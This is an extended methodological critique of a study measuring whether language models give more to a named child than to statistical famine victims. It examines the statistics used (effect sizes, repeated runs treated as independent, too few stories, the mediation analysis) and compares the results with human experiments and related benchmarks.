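Raiyan sorts half of the 16 models into three groups. The "Hyper-Empathic" models (Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3 70B Instruct) favour the child most strongly. The "Rationally Inverted" models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6) favour the famine victims. The "Safety-Clamped" models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct) always give $5.

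Raiyan describes the hyper-empathic models as heavily trained to be helpful and harmless, and as consistently giving a named child the full $5. Of these models, only Llama 3 70B Instruct consistently gave the full $5. Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B averaged less, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Granite, which are outside the group, gave every child the full amount. Training does not set the group apart either, because Claude and GPT-5.2 are also commercial assistants with extensive training of this kind, and they lean the other way.

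"Rationally Inverted" is the most doubtful label. If a dollar does as much good for the child as for the famine victims, a model that reasoned purely about consequences might well give both the same amount. The label also implies a settled preference, but none of the three models gives more on average to the famine victims at both temperatures. The table shows the child's average minus the famine victims' average at each temperature, with the two least stable models from the top of the ranking for comparison.

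| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +$0.40 | −$1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.00 | −$0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −$0.20 | $0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −$0.40 | +$2.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +$0.17 | +$2.00 |

GPT-5.2 favours the child at temperature 0 and the famine victims at 0.7, and GPT-OSS-120B does the reverse. Raiyan suggests that GPT-5.2's training gave it competing objectives, helpfulness and utilitarian fairness, and that the temperature determines which has more influence, but the experiment doesn't test this. Raiyan also describes the ranking of models as broadly consistent across temperatures, but GPT-OSS-120B moves from near the bottom at 0 to the top at 0.7.

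The evidence also doesn't consistently support the claim that reasoning models invert the effect. The best support comes from DeepSeek, which built R1 from V3 and trained it to reason at length before answering. R1 gave the child 30 cents less than the famine victims, while V3 gave the child 71 cents more. But three other reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, favoured the child by 40 cents to $1.60. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B showed no reliable preference. I can't find a rule about reasoning that fits all six models.

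### What a gift of $5 can hide

If a model always gives the maximum, its answers don't show whom it prefers. Suppose one model would give the child $6 and the famine victims $20 if the scale allowed it, and another would do the reverse. With a maximum of $5, both would give $5 to each, as would a model with no preference. Raiyan recognises this and classes the two ceiling models as giving no discriminative response. That is a better description than "Safety-Clamped", because the replies do not show that safety training caused the generosity.

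Leaving these two models out raises the pooled d from 0.223 to 0.265, so Raiyan concludes that 0.223 is, if anything, an underestimate. That is right if the two models have a hidden preference for the child, but they could as easily have one for the famine victims.

The ceiling also affects models that reach it only for the child. Llama 3 70B Instruct and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a child less than $5, so a ten-dollar budget might have revealed a larger gap. Each model also rated how upsetting and touching it found the appeal, and these ratings predicted gifts better for the famine victims (a correlation of 0.59) than for the child (0.35). In the 2006 experiment, by contrast, people's ratings predicted gifts best among those who read about Rokia without a lesson. Raiyan points out that gifts bunched at the $5 ceiling have little room to rise with the ratings, which could explain the lower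 correlation for the child.

One way to distinguish between models that give $5 to both Rokia and the famine is to make them choose between the two. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) similarly includes a forced choice among several measures of altruism in 24 models. On a test of implicit associations, 42 percent of the models scored close to the top of the scale. When the models had to choose between two options, the share of altruistic choices ranged from 48 to 85 percent across models.

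### Telling models to be consistent

In Raiyan's third experiment, the prompt includes a paragraph about the identifiable victim effect before the appeal. Two versions of the paragraph reuse the lesson Small and colleagues gave their participants, one in its original wording and one in the reversed wording. The third describes giving more to identifiable victims as irrational and adds an instruction to be consistent and rational and to put resources where they can do the most good.

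The child received more in all three conditions. The effect size (d) was 0.35 with the first wording, 0.30 with the reversed wording and 0.27 with the instruction to be rational, and these differences are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.66). Over all 5,685 replies, the child received about $3.15 and the famine victims about $2.82. The instruction to be rational raised gifts to both.

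Either of the first two wordings lowered people's gifts to Rokia to about what they gave the famine victims, but the models still gave her about a third of a dollar more.

This may be a failure to follow a plain instruction, but the design of the experiment complicates that reading. Each model saw only one appeal, so to be consistent it would have had to work out what it would have given in response to another. The instruction to do the most good could also favour Rokia, since hers is the only appeal with a promise that the money will change a life. Every prompt also included the participant persona, which tells the model to answer naturally, as a person would. A model that followed this instruction had a reason to reproduce the bias that the next paragraph of the prompt told it to avoid.

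Every version of the experiment includes a paragraph about research, so the experiment alone cannot show whether the instruction reduced the gap. The closest comparisons are the plain versions in the other experiments, where the gap ranged from 16 to 36 cents. The gap here was 33 cents, toward the upper end of that range.

### The missing answers about advice

The advisory question is the most realistic of the three, because people are more likely to ask a chatbot where to donate their own money than to pay it $5 for filling in a survey. But Raiyan reports no results for that question, and doesn't compare the first-person question with the third-person one or the personas with each other. Raiyan states that the code and processed data are public, so a breakdown by question would have to be worked out from them. But if the basic experiment really had only four combinations, the data cannot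 contain advisory answers for every persona and appeal.

Models' advice may not follow the same pattern as their first-person gifts. A model may give away its imaginary $5 freely but be more careful with someone else's. When advising, it may also consider things it ignores when donating, such as whether the person can afford to give. Either tendency could change the total with or without changing the gap between the child and the famine victims.

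Small changes to a question can greatly change the amounts. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) has models divide money among several written requests for aid. It compares people whose hardship has structural causes with people who brought it on themselves, but does not compare named with statistical victims. With the basic wording, the median gap between the two groups across models was $165. Adding a phrase about who would benefit most raised it to $280, and a phrase about who was most deserving raised it to $381. The ranking of the models was more stable than the dollar amounts, so a ranking based on first-person gifts might carry over to advice better than the size of the gap would.

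### Comparing models with people

Raiyan compares the pooled d of 0.223 in models with a d of about 0.10 in people, from Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. In the abstract and results, Raiyan describes the effect in models as about twice the human one, but the discussion describes it as one that "closely tracks" the human figure, and the conclusion describes the two as comparable. The first description is accurate, since 0.223 is 2.2 times 0.10, while the later ones are fair only in that both effects are small.

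The estimates for both models and humans are uncertain. Including all 3,726 replies lowers the models' d to about 0.13, close to the human figure. Correcting the human studies for publication bias brings their average close to zero, which leaves the ratio between the two with little meaning. Raiyan also takes 0.10 as the human figure for single victims and infers that the overall human effect is even smaller, but Majumder and colleagues report 0.10 as the average across all the effects in the meta-analysis.

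A more basic difficulty is that answers vary for different reasons in people and in models. In the pooled model data, much of the variation comes from differences between products. For example, Claude usually gives $3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always gives $5. Within a single model, much of it may come from differences between the five versions of each appeal, because the averages at temperature 0.7 are almost all multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if a model gave the same answer each time a version was repeated.

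The pooled d therefore depends on which models are included, even if no model changes its answers, and it changed when Raiyan left out the two ceiling models. It also depends on the pooling method. A simple average of the d values in the table, with the two undefined ones counted as zero, is 0.37, which is two thirds larger than the headline figure from the same replies.

The models' effect is smaller when measured against the spread of people's gifts. People's gifts to Rokia in 2006 had a standard deviation of $2.10, while the models' gifts had a pooled standard deviation of about $1.22. With the wider spread, the same 27-cent gap would give a d of 0.13 instead of 0.223, and the 17-cent gap across all replies would give 0.08.

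Expressing the gap as a share of the available money avoids using the spread. In the first study of 2006, the gap in Rokia's favor was about 33 percent of the $5. In the experiment with videos about Somalia, people gave more after the stories than after the charts, by 8 percent of their $2 bonus, though that difference could be due to chance. The models' headline gap is about 5 percent of their $5, and the gap across all replies is about 3 percent. On this measure, the average model shows a weaker effect than either group of people, while GPT-OSS-120B, at 32 percent, is close to the 2006 result.

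Other researchers have compared models with people in the units of the answer scale. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examines a different effect, the tendency to judge a victim as more moral than someone who has not been harmed. On a nine-point scale, being the victim of a minor harm raised DeepSeek V3.1's rating by 0.5 points, close to the human result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating by 1.9 points. Readers can see which model is closer to people without knowing how much the answers varied. Donations could be compared in the same way if people and models answered the same prompts with the same limits.

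### Independent tests and newer models

No one appears to have published an independent replication of either experiment by October 2026, and Raiyan's page still listed the paper as under review in June. No one seems to have tested the same contrast on models released since the paper appeared in April 2026 either.

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in news stories that could bias a reader, covers the identifiable victim effect but does not compare what models give to a named child and to a statistic. A story about one named person counts as an example only if it displaces the wider evidence, so a personal story accompanied by statistics does not count. A model could learn to find such passages and still give more to Rokia than to the famine victims, since recognising the technique in someone else's writing is a different task from responding to it.

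An informal forum post, *The AIs seem like EAs*, looks at which causes newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, recommend. EAs are effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it will do the most good. The post does not test whether a single child's story would sway the models, though a model that recommends such causes in general may seem unlikely to be swayed. Raiyan cautions that the effect sizes are for the model versions available when the data were collected and may not hold for later ones.

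## How much a model's repeated answers prove

The p-value for Raiyan's headline gap is two in a million, calculated by treating every reply as a separate observation, as if about 1,850 people had each answered once. Most of the replies are repeats, in which the same model reads the same appeal at the same temperature, so the p-value may overstate the evidence against chance.

### One model, many runs

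If 100 people read about Rokia and give $3 on average, the result is some evidence about people who took no part, because the 100 differ in income, upbringing and opinion of charities. A hundred runs of one prompt on one model can show precisely how that model answers the prompt, but not how other models would. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, draws the same distinction. Repeated replies may be independent draws from one model, but counting them as independent participants makes the sample look larger than it is.

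Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) write in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that researchers usually do the opposite and treat each fresh prompt as an independent observation. They recommend choosing the number of runs by ordinary power analysis, which calculates how many subjects an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. This works for a claim about one model and one prompt. But Raiyan's claim is about named children and language models in general, so it has to hold for stories and models that the experiment did not include.

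Power analysis is also unreliable when a model's answers barely vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites a study in which the small spread of a model's answers made a fraction of the usual sample look sufficient. It advises researchers to count independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of replies. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) runs its models at several temperatures because low variance can inflate effect sizes. Raising the temperature doesn't make the replies independent units, though, because they still come from one model responding to the same story.

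Resampling has a similar limit. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) repeatedly drew subsets of 60 simulated participants per model to see how precision changed with their number. This can show whether more simulated participants would improve precision, but not what a different prompt would have produced. The prompt wording changed before the main experiment, and the paper acknowledges not testing whether the variance stayed the same.

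A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much repeats are worth. If a model reads k stories m times each, then

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two replies to the same story. Take five stories with ten runs each. If ρ is 0, the 50 replies count as 50. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about nine, and even a million runs per story would never count as more than ten. If ρ is 1, every repeat is a copy and the 50 replies count as five.

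### Five stories behind the replies

Raiyan's averages suggest that ρ was close to 1. At temperature 0.7, 13 of the models have all 50 replies about named children and all 50 about the famine. The average of 50 whole-dollar gifts can be any multiple of two cents, but all 26 averages are multiples of 20 cents. Nine of them are exactly $5, and each of the other 17 would have had only about one chance in ten of being a multiple of 20 cents if the replies had varied freely. Five versions of each appeal, with the same answer on every run of a given version, would always produce this pattern, because the average would be the sum of five whole-dollar amounts divided by five.

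The incomplete sets also fit. Kimi K2.5 has 15 replies at temperature 0, with averages of $3.67 and $3.50. Those are $11 spread over three stories and $7 over two, with three runs of each. (Raiyan's main text mentions three wordings of each appeal and the appendix lists five, and the averages fit five.)

Claude Opus 4.6 is the easiest case to work through. At temperature 0 it made 15 gifts to named children, averaging $2.80, and 15 to the famine victims, averaging $3.00. Suppose that three of the gifts to children were $2 and the other twelve were $3, while all the famine gifts were $3:

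- The children's average is (3 × 2 + 12 × 3) / 15 = $2.80.
- The squared deviations from that average add up to 3 × 0.64 + 12 × 0.04 = 2.4. The famine gifts do not vary, so they add nothing.
- The pooled standard deviation is √(2.4 / 28) = 0.293.
- d = −0.20 / 0.293 = −0.683, exactly the published figure.

No other combination of whole-dollar gifts fits. The three $2 gifts most likely came from the same story, since each story was run three times at a nearly deterministic setting, but the published averages can't show this. If so, the whole effect comes from one story in five. Assuming one fixed answer per story also reproduces every other non-zero d in the two temperature tables. Only the individual replies could confirm this reconstruction.

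If the reconstruction is right, each comparison has five independent gifts on each side instead of 15 or 50. The table shows the p-value under both counts for three models.

| Model and temperature | d | p, counting every reply | p, counting each story once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 0 | −0.68 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 0 | −0.39 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 0.7 | +2.64 | below one in a billion | 0.005 |
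| GPT-5.2, 0 | +0.44 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2, 0.7 | −1.57 | below one in a billion | 0.06 |

Raiyan calls Claude's preference for the famine victims at temperature 0 significant, but its p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even when every reply is counted. Testing 13 models at two temperatures gives 26 comparisons. Ten have a p-value below 0.05 when every reply is counted, but only two do when each story is counted once. Those two are Llama 3 70B Instruct at temperature 0 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.7, and both favour the child. The other models may well have real preferences too, since a test with five stories on each side can detect only very large ones.

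### When the temperature reverses the result

GPT-OSS-120B's d rises from −0.39 at temperature 0 to +2.64 at 0.7, while GPT-5.2's falls from +0.44 to −1.57. For GPT-OSS-120B, Raiyan suggests that the most probable reply reflects a balanced concern for cost-effectiveness, while random sampling brings out a strong preference for the identified victim. But neither model's gap at temperature 0 is distinguishable from zero, so there may be no preference at that temperature to explain. Across the 13 models, the d values at the two temperatures correlate at about 0.19, which is low if d measures a stable trait.

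Ten identical answers to every story would be surprising at temperature 0.7, which is supposed to let answers vary. They are also hard to reconcile with the answers at temperature 0. If DeepSeek V3 gave a child the same amount all ten times at 0.7, that amount was almost certainly its most probable answer, so it should have given the same amount at temperature 0. But its gifts to the five children total $17 at temperature 0 and $23 at 0.7.

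One possible explanation is a cache, which stores the first reply to a prompt and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated. Ten runs would then be one answer copied ten times, and a reversal between temperatures could be a chance difference between two single answers. Nothing in the paper confirms this. The models may instead have been very consistent, with something else changing between the two batches of runs.

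### Each model as one observation

A simple way to avoid counting repeated answers as separate evidence is to take one number from each model. The 16 published d values average 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.78, when the two undefined values are counted as zero. The standard error is 0.78 / √16, or about 0.19, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.79. In dollars, the average gap is 30 cents, with an interval from −12 to 73 cents. The p-value for the average d is about 0.08 instead of 0.000002.

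The result is so close to the threshold that including or excluding one model changes which side it falls on. Without the smaller Llama base model, which often failed to follow the answer format, the interval for d runs from 0.03 to 0.86. The average model in this set probably favours the child, but the size of the preference is very uncertain.

Even 16 overstates the number of independent observations, because four of the models are versions of Llama 3, three come from OpenAI, and all of them learned from overlapping text. The models also aren't a random sample, so it isn't clear which population the average describes.

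The differences between models seem better supported, since the d values range from −0.85 to 1.56, but some of that spread must come from the small number of stories. In the reconstruction, variation between stories alone would produce nearly two fifths of the variance in the models' dollar gaps at temperature 0.7. The rest could reflect real differences between models.

### What the safeguards repair

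Raiyan knows that repeated runs are not independent and describes several precautions. One is to give each model equal weight, so that models with more replies do not dominate. The headline averages of $4.06 and $3.79 do not follow this rule. Counting every listed reply once reproduces them, while equal weights give $3.98 and $3.68. (Averages over the full set of replies are lower still.)

Another precaution is a statistical model with a separate starting level for each language model. Leaving out the terms for other experimental factors, it has the form

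gift = μ + αI + u + ε

where μ is the overall level, I is 1 for a named child and 0 for the famine, α is the effect of identification, u is the language model's general generosity and ε is whatever is left over. The term u deals with one real problem, which is that some language models give more than others whatever the appeal. Raiyan claims that it also prevents inflation of the effective sample size. It can't do that alone, because the equation assumes the same α for every language model and treats the leftover variation in each reply as independent, even when ten replies are copies. A fuller version would be

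gift = μ + (α + v)I + u + w + ε

Here v allows the effect of identification to differ between language models, and w is the effect of the particular story. With these terms included, running the same stories more times soon stops reducing the uncertainty about α.

Psychologists call the omission of w the *fixed-effect fallacy*, because the analysis treats a few sampled stories as if they were the only ones of interest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to language models and splits the variation in their output into parts due to the prompt, the model and repeated runs. Researchers can make the same mistake in experiments on people. Small and colleagues tested 121 participants in their first experiment but used only one story about a child and one letter about a famine, so Raiyan's five versions of each are an improvement.

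Raiyan's five versions do little to show that the result holds for other kinds of need, since they all describe hunger in Africa and use the same charity and the same five dollars. Raiyan also doesn't report the gifts for each story, so readers can't see whether one child accounts for most of a gap.

Raiyan's plan also includes a meta-analysis that treats each model's effect as one observation, which is the right way to handle repeated runs. The paper calls its headline result "meta-analytic", but the p-value matches one calculated by counting each reply as an observation. Leaving out the two models that always give $5 removes answers that could not have shown a gap, but it doesn't increase the number of stories. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help either if the original p-values are already too small.

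Raiyan argues that more than three runs at temperature 0 would not make the averages much more precise. That is probably true, and on this evidence it is also true of the ten runs at temperature 0.7, so the experiment needed more stories rather than more runs.

### How far wording moves moral answers

Five versions of an appeal may be too few if models respond to its wording as well as its substance. The best evidence that they do comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another model then rewrote the disputes. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

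Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, close to the 8.3 percent that changed when the models read the same text again. Retelling the dispute from another point of view, or as a plain first-person account without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3 percent. Overall, these changes moved verdicts from blaming one side toward blaming both or neither.

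The layout of the prompt mattered about as much. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models, giving the same verdict all three times for 96.1 percent of disputes. But 39 percent of its verdicts changed when the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. They tested this on only 100 disputes, but the difference is too large for the small sample to explain. A model can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on a detail unrelated to the moral question.

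Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts across the four models. Raiyan asks for the donation first and the reasons last, so the reverse order might produce different gifts. Wang and colleagues found similar sensitivity in economic games, including one in which a player divides money with someone else. Replacing open answers with multiple-choice options significantly changed the results of all four of their models in about half of the games. Raiyan also uses multiple choice, with six whole-dollar options.

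None of this shows that different wording would eliminate the gap between gifts to a named child and gifts to famine victims, since a change that raises both equally doesn't affect the gap. But with five stories, a few shifts in one condition are enough to create or hide a gap of 20 cents.

### An adequate sample of stories

The reconstruction gives a rough idea of how many stories a better experiment needs. Among models whose gifts vary at all, gifts to different versions of the same appeal have a standard deviation of about 90 cents. With five versions on each side, a single model's gap has to exceed about $1.30 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The number of stories needed on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given gap is approximately

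k = 2 × (2.8 × s / gap)²

where s is the standard deviation between stories. For a gap of 25 cents and an s of 90 cents, k is about 200.

Matched pairs would reduce this number. Both descriptions in a pair would give the same need, charity and promise about how the money will help, but one would present a particular person and the other a statistic. The number of pairs needed would then depend on the spread of the differences within pairs. If that spread were 60 cents, about 45 pairs would be enough. The 60 cents is a guess that pilot data could replace.

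The pairs should differ in more than names. A good set would cover floods, surgery and homelessness as well as hunger, adults as well as children, and rich countries as well as poor ones, and would preferably be written by several people. New stories would also make it less likely that the test was in a model's training data. Some pairs should include small changes that ought to alter the answer, because a model that gives the same answer anyway isn't taking account of the details. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) uses moral scenarios of this kind, in which a slight rewording changes the meaning.

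Two or three runs per story would show how consistent the answers are, and the remaining runs should use new stories. If ρ is 0.5, 400 replies spread over 200 stories give as much information as about 267 independent replies, while 400 replies to five stories give as much as about ten. Researchers can easily try another wording or another way of extracting the amounts, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* also recommends that they register in advance which comparisons they will count.

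Testing a model on more stories can establish what that model does, which is all a charity needs to know when choosing a model to rank its appeals. A claim about models in general also requires testing more models. If their d values vary as much as Raiyan's 16 do, estimating the average to within 0.2 would take nearly 60 unrelated models, so results for individual models are likely to be more useful than an average for some time.

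## Which details about a victim change the gift

A model that gives more to Rokia than to the famine victims could be responding to her name, age, country or life story, to her being one person, or to being told who will receive the money. Three of Raiyan's experiments vary some of these details separately.

In all three, the model is told to answer as a study participant would and can give up to $5. The money now goes toward "the medical treatment described below" instead of to Save the Children. The children in these stories are in hospital and may die, while Rokia in the original letter was poor and hungry.

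### One child or eight

The first experiment, with 8,275 usable replies, follows Kogut and Ritov in describing either one sick child or eight. The least detailed version mentions a child at a medical centre in sub-Saharan Africa whose life is in danger from severe malnutrition and a treatable illness. Another version gives an age, a third gives an age and a name, and the most detailed gives an age, a name and a short biography. Rokia, for example, has large brown eyes and two small braids, used to help her mother carry water from the village well, and now weighs only 28 pounds.

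| Victims | No identifying details | Full story | Increase | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child | $3.33 | $3.59 | $0.26 | 0.25 |
| Eight children | $3.13 | $3.59 | $0.46 | 0.38 |

In Kogut and Ritov's study, identification raised pledges for one child but not for eight, a pattern called the singularity effect. In the models, identification raised gifts to both the single child and the group, with a larger increase for the group. The models also differ from the 1,835 people in the later replication, for whom identification made almost no difference in either case.

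The larger gain for groups is less certain than the thousands of replies suggest, because the full group story always describes the same eight children. The full stories also add that the children weigh far less than they should, so some of the increase may be a response to how ill the children seem.

With the full story, the average gifts to one child and to eight differed by less than half a cent. The single child received $3.59 and each of the eight received 45 cents, so the scope exponent b was almost exactly 0. Without identifying details, b was about −0.03, the same as for unidentified children in the human replication. Identification therefore removed a small disadvantage for groups, but it did not make gifts increase with the number of ill children.

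As with the famine letter, equal gifts are defensible if $5 buys the same amount of help either way, but the prompt doesn't include the price of the treatment. Equal gifts would be harder to defend if each one paid for everyone's treatment. The averages could also be equal because some models give more to the group and others give less.

### From an unnamed child to a life story

The second experiment (6,148 replies) always describes one child and adds one detail at a time. The descriptions go from an unnamed child to "a 7-year-old child", "a 7-year-old girl", Rokia, Rokia from Bamako in Mali, and finally the full story.

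Adding the child's age increased the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase at any step. The average then fell as the description added her sex, name and home, reaching a low of $3.27, and recovered to $3.62 with the full story. If $3.27 is the lowest of the six averages, the barest description must have averaged at least that much, and the description that added only her age at least $3.65. In that case, adding her age brought in at least as much as the full story, and adding her sex, name and home cancelled the gain.

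Raiyan calls this "demographic detail fatigue". On this account, a list of attributes makes the child look like a data point, and only a story makes her seem like a person again. A simpler explanation for the first step, which Raiyan acknowledges, is that age signals vulnerability. How well this explanation works depends on the starting description, which is "a person in need" in the body of the paper and "a child" in the appendix. If it was "a person in need", the first step turned someone who might have been a healthy adult into a small child, but it added much less if the description was already "a child".

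Vulnerability can't explain why gifts then fell, since giving the seven-year-old's name, Rokia, doesn't make her less vulnerable. Detail fatigue fits the fall, but Raiyan had predicted a threshold and introduced the term only after seeing the results. The later rise in gifts doesn't settle the matter either, because the full story adds a sign of vulnerability, Rokia's dangerously low weight, along with details about her braids and younger brother.

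Chance may explain part of the pattern. The variation between stories, estimated earlier at about 90 cents within a typical model, implies a standard error of at least 13 cents for the difference between two of these averages. The total fall of 38 cents or more is probably too large to be chance, but its three steps average about 13 cents each, so the experiment can't show which detail was responsible. For instance, naming Mali might have lowered gifts by making the child seem far away, if the earlier descriptions did not mention Africa.

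Each detail may also matter less when others accompany it. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, found something like this when they gave four models accounts of emotional experiences and varied the age, gender and culture of the person describing them. They scored the models' replies for several kinds of empathy on scales from 0 to 2. When Llama 3 70B knew only that the person was 55 or over, its score for exploring that person's feelings fell by 0.667. When the description could also include gender and culture, the same age lowered the score by only 0.003.

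If the effect of age on donations shrinks in the same way, the 38-cent gain would disappear as the child's description included more attributes, whether or not they made the child seem less like a person. The comparison is loose because Malik and colleagues varied the user's identity and measured the wording of the model's reply.

A better experiment would vary each detail independently and include adults. A 40-year-old should receive less than a person of unstated age if age matters because it signals vulnerability, but more if any identifying detail increases gifts. Adding irrelevant facts, such as the day of the week the child was born, would test whether detail itself lowers gifts.

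### Emily, Katya and Rokia

The third experiment (5,989 replies) compares a named seven-year-old girl with statistics about sick or poor children in her region. The girl is Rokia in Mali, Katya in Moldova or Emily in Appalachia, a mountainous region of the eastern United States with high poverty rates. Raiyan's overall averages imply the figure for Katya, and the others come directly from the paper.

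| Place | Named girl | Regional statistics | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.08 | $2.88 | $1.20 | 1.26 |
| Moldova | $3.89 | $2.86 | $1.03 | 1.14 |
| Mali | $3.80 | $2.80 | $1.00 | 0.99 |

These differences are about four times the 27-cent gap in the basic experiment. Less varied answers raise the d values a little, but the dollar amounts show that most of the increase is real. The increase comes almost entirely from larger gifts to the named children. When models answered as study participants in two of the earlier experiments, the famine statistics also raised about $2.80, but the named child raised only about $3.

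The paired texts describe unequal need. Each girl is receiving treatment and may die without more money. In the statistics for Mali and its neighbours, more than three million children face severe food insecurity and more than 500,000 have serious, treatable conditions without adequate care. The statistics don't describe anyone as about to die. They also don't describe a treatment, although the money in the prompt is for "the medical treatment described below", so a model that reads them has to infer what the money would do.

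The one-or-eight experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters, since it uses the same donation prompt and participant persona. Its least detailed text describes a single child in danger of death, with no name, age or biography. That child received an average of $3.33, 53 cents more than the statistics for Mali and its neighbours. A full story added another 26 cents, and Rokia in the third experiment received 21 cents more than that. So about half of the $1 gap between Rokia and the statistics appears without any identifying details.

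The 53-cent step still combines several changes. The text describes one child instead of many, the threat of death instead of serious illness, and a treatment that the gift can fund instead of a regional problem. It also makes clear who will benefit, and a gift to one child meets a larger share of the need described.

None of Raiyan's ten experiments isolates certainty about who will benefit, as Small and Loewenstein did with the letter from Habitat for Humanity.

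Raiyan interprets the difference between Emily and Rokia as a modest preference for victims who are culturally close. Emily received 28 cents more on average, while gifts prompted by statistics differed by only eight cents between the United States and Mali. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave Emily $4.53 and Rokia $2.76. If the average weights every model equally, GPT-OSS-20B accounts for about two fifths of the 28-cent difference, and the other models gave Emily about 18 cents more on average.

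The prompt doesn't specify where the model's imagined participant lives, so Emily is "near" only if the participant is American. The girls also differ in weight, although Raiyan describes the profiles as matched for severity. Emily weighs 35 pounds, Katya 30 and Rokia 28. A model that gave more to the sickest child would favour Rokia, so the experiment may understate a preference for Americans. But each country has only one story, so some models may have responded to Emily's books and her dog, Biscuit, rather than to her nationality.

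### What other studies find about group bias

*FairFund-Bench* finds no general preference for people from majority groups, which makes Emily's advantage harder to interpret. It uses names to suggest race and gender in requests for medical, rent and education money, all set in the United States. When 14 models rated requests one at a time, the way Raiyan's models judged children, they gave Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher priority than white claimants, by 0.05 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests together, they placed Asian claimants slightly below white ones.

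The models also divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested different races, the typical model always divided the money equally. When the claimants also had different stories, it did so only 2 percent of the time, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. So a model that divides money equally in an obvious test of fairness may not treat people equally when their stories differ. A claimant's conduct had a much larger effect. People who blamed their hardship on something like heavy drinking received $795 more if they had begun to address it.

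Nationality and religion can matter more when a model plays a member of a particular group. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told four models to answer as, for example, a white person or a person from Japan. The models read 6,050 short accounts of emotional experiences and predicted how intensely the person in each account felt the emotion. The researchers varied that person's group while keeping the account the same.

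Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model Hou and colleagues tested, predicted stronger feelings for members of its assigned group. For race, the gap was 1.73 standard deviations of the average predictions for different pairs of groups, or about 27 points on a scale from 0 to 100, given the spread the researchers report. Across all prompts and types of group, the gap averaged 2.11 standard deviations for this model and only 0.13 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which sometimes favoured other religions over its assigned one.

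Stricter instructions to stay in character increased the smaller model's nationality gap from 2.40 to 3.78. The model may have been portraying a prejudice it attributes to people, so its predictions do not show how it would divide money without an assigned identity. A direct test of group bias in giving could combine the two methods by assigning the model a nationality and asking it to help children from that country or another.

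### Does distress explain the gifts?

In the experiment with one child or eight, models also gave ratings for distress (worried, upset, sad, disturbed and troubled) and, separately, for sympathy and compassion. Raiyan used these ratings in a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. The proposed explanation is that identifying a victim increases distress, which in turn increases the gift.

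The calculation has three steps:

- Estimate how much identification raises distress, called *a*. Raiyan's published figures imply about 0.17 points on the seven-point scale.
- Estimate how much larger the gift is for each extra point of distress, called *b*, while holding identification and empathy fixed. This is about $0.66.
- Multiply the two. The part of the effect that passes through distress is a × b, or about 11 cents.

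The total effect of identification in this analysis is 41 cents, so distress accounts for about 27 percent of it. Empathy accounts for about two cents, or 6 percent. The other 28 cents is the *direct effect*, which the ratings do not explain. Raiyan concludes that models, like the people in Kogut and Ritov's work, give more in response to distress than to empathy.

However, the prompt requires the model to state its gift before its ratings, so its written distress rating can depend on the gift but can't have influenced it. The model may have formed something like a distress rating before choosing an amount, but the rating it writes afterwards doesn't show that it did.

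The calculation can attribute the effect to distress even when distress had no influence on the gift. Suppose a model chooses its gift from the description alone, then rates its distress one point higher than the number of dollars it gave. If identifying the victim raises its average gift from $3 to $4, its average distress rises from 4 to 5. Within each kind of description, every extra point of distress still goes with an extra dollar, so the calculation would attribute the whole increase to distress.

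Reversing the order of the questions would not solve the problem, because a model that rates its distress first may choose a gift that fits the rating. A more alarming description can also raise both numbers without either causing the other, and some models may give high numbers to every question. Raiyan could randomly assign the descriptions but not the distress. Raiyan resampled the replies repeatedly to obtain confidence intervals, which measure how precise the estimates are under the assumed causal chain from description to distress to gift but do not test that assumption.

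Raiyan's own results also fit poorly with distress as the main explanation. The estimated effect of identification through distress is about 21 cents larger for one child than for eight. If the pooled estimate of 11 cents is roughly the average of the two, distress accounts for about 21 cents of the effect for one child and almost none of the effect for eight. But identification increased gifts to the single child by only 26 cents and gifts to the group by 46, so something else would have to explain nearly all of the group's increase.

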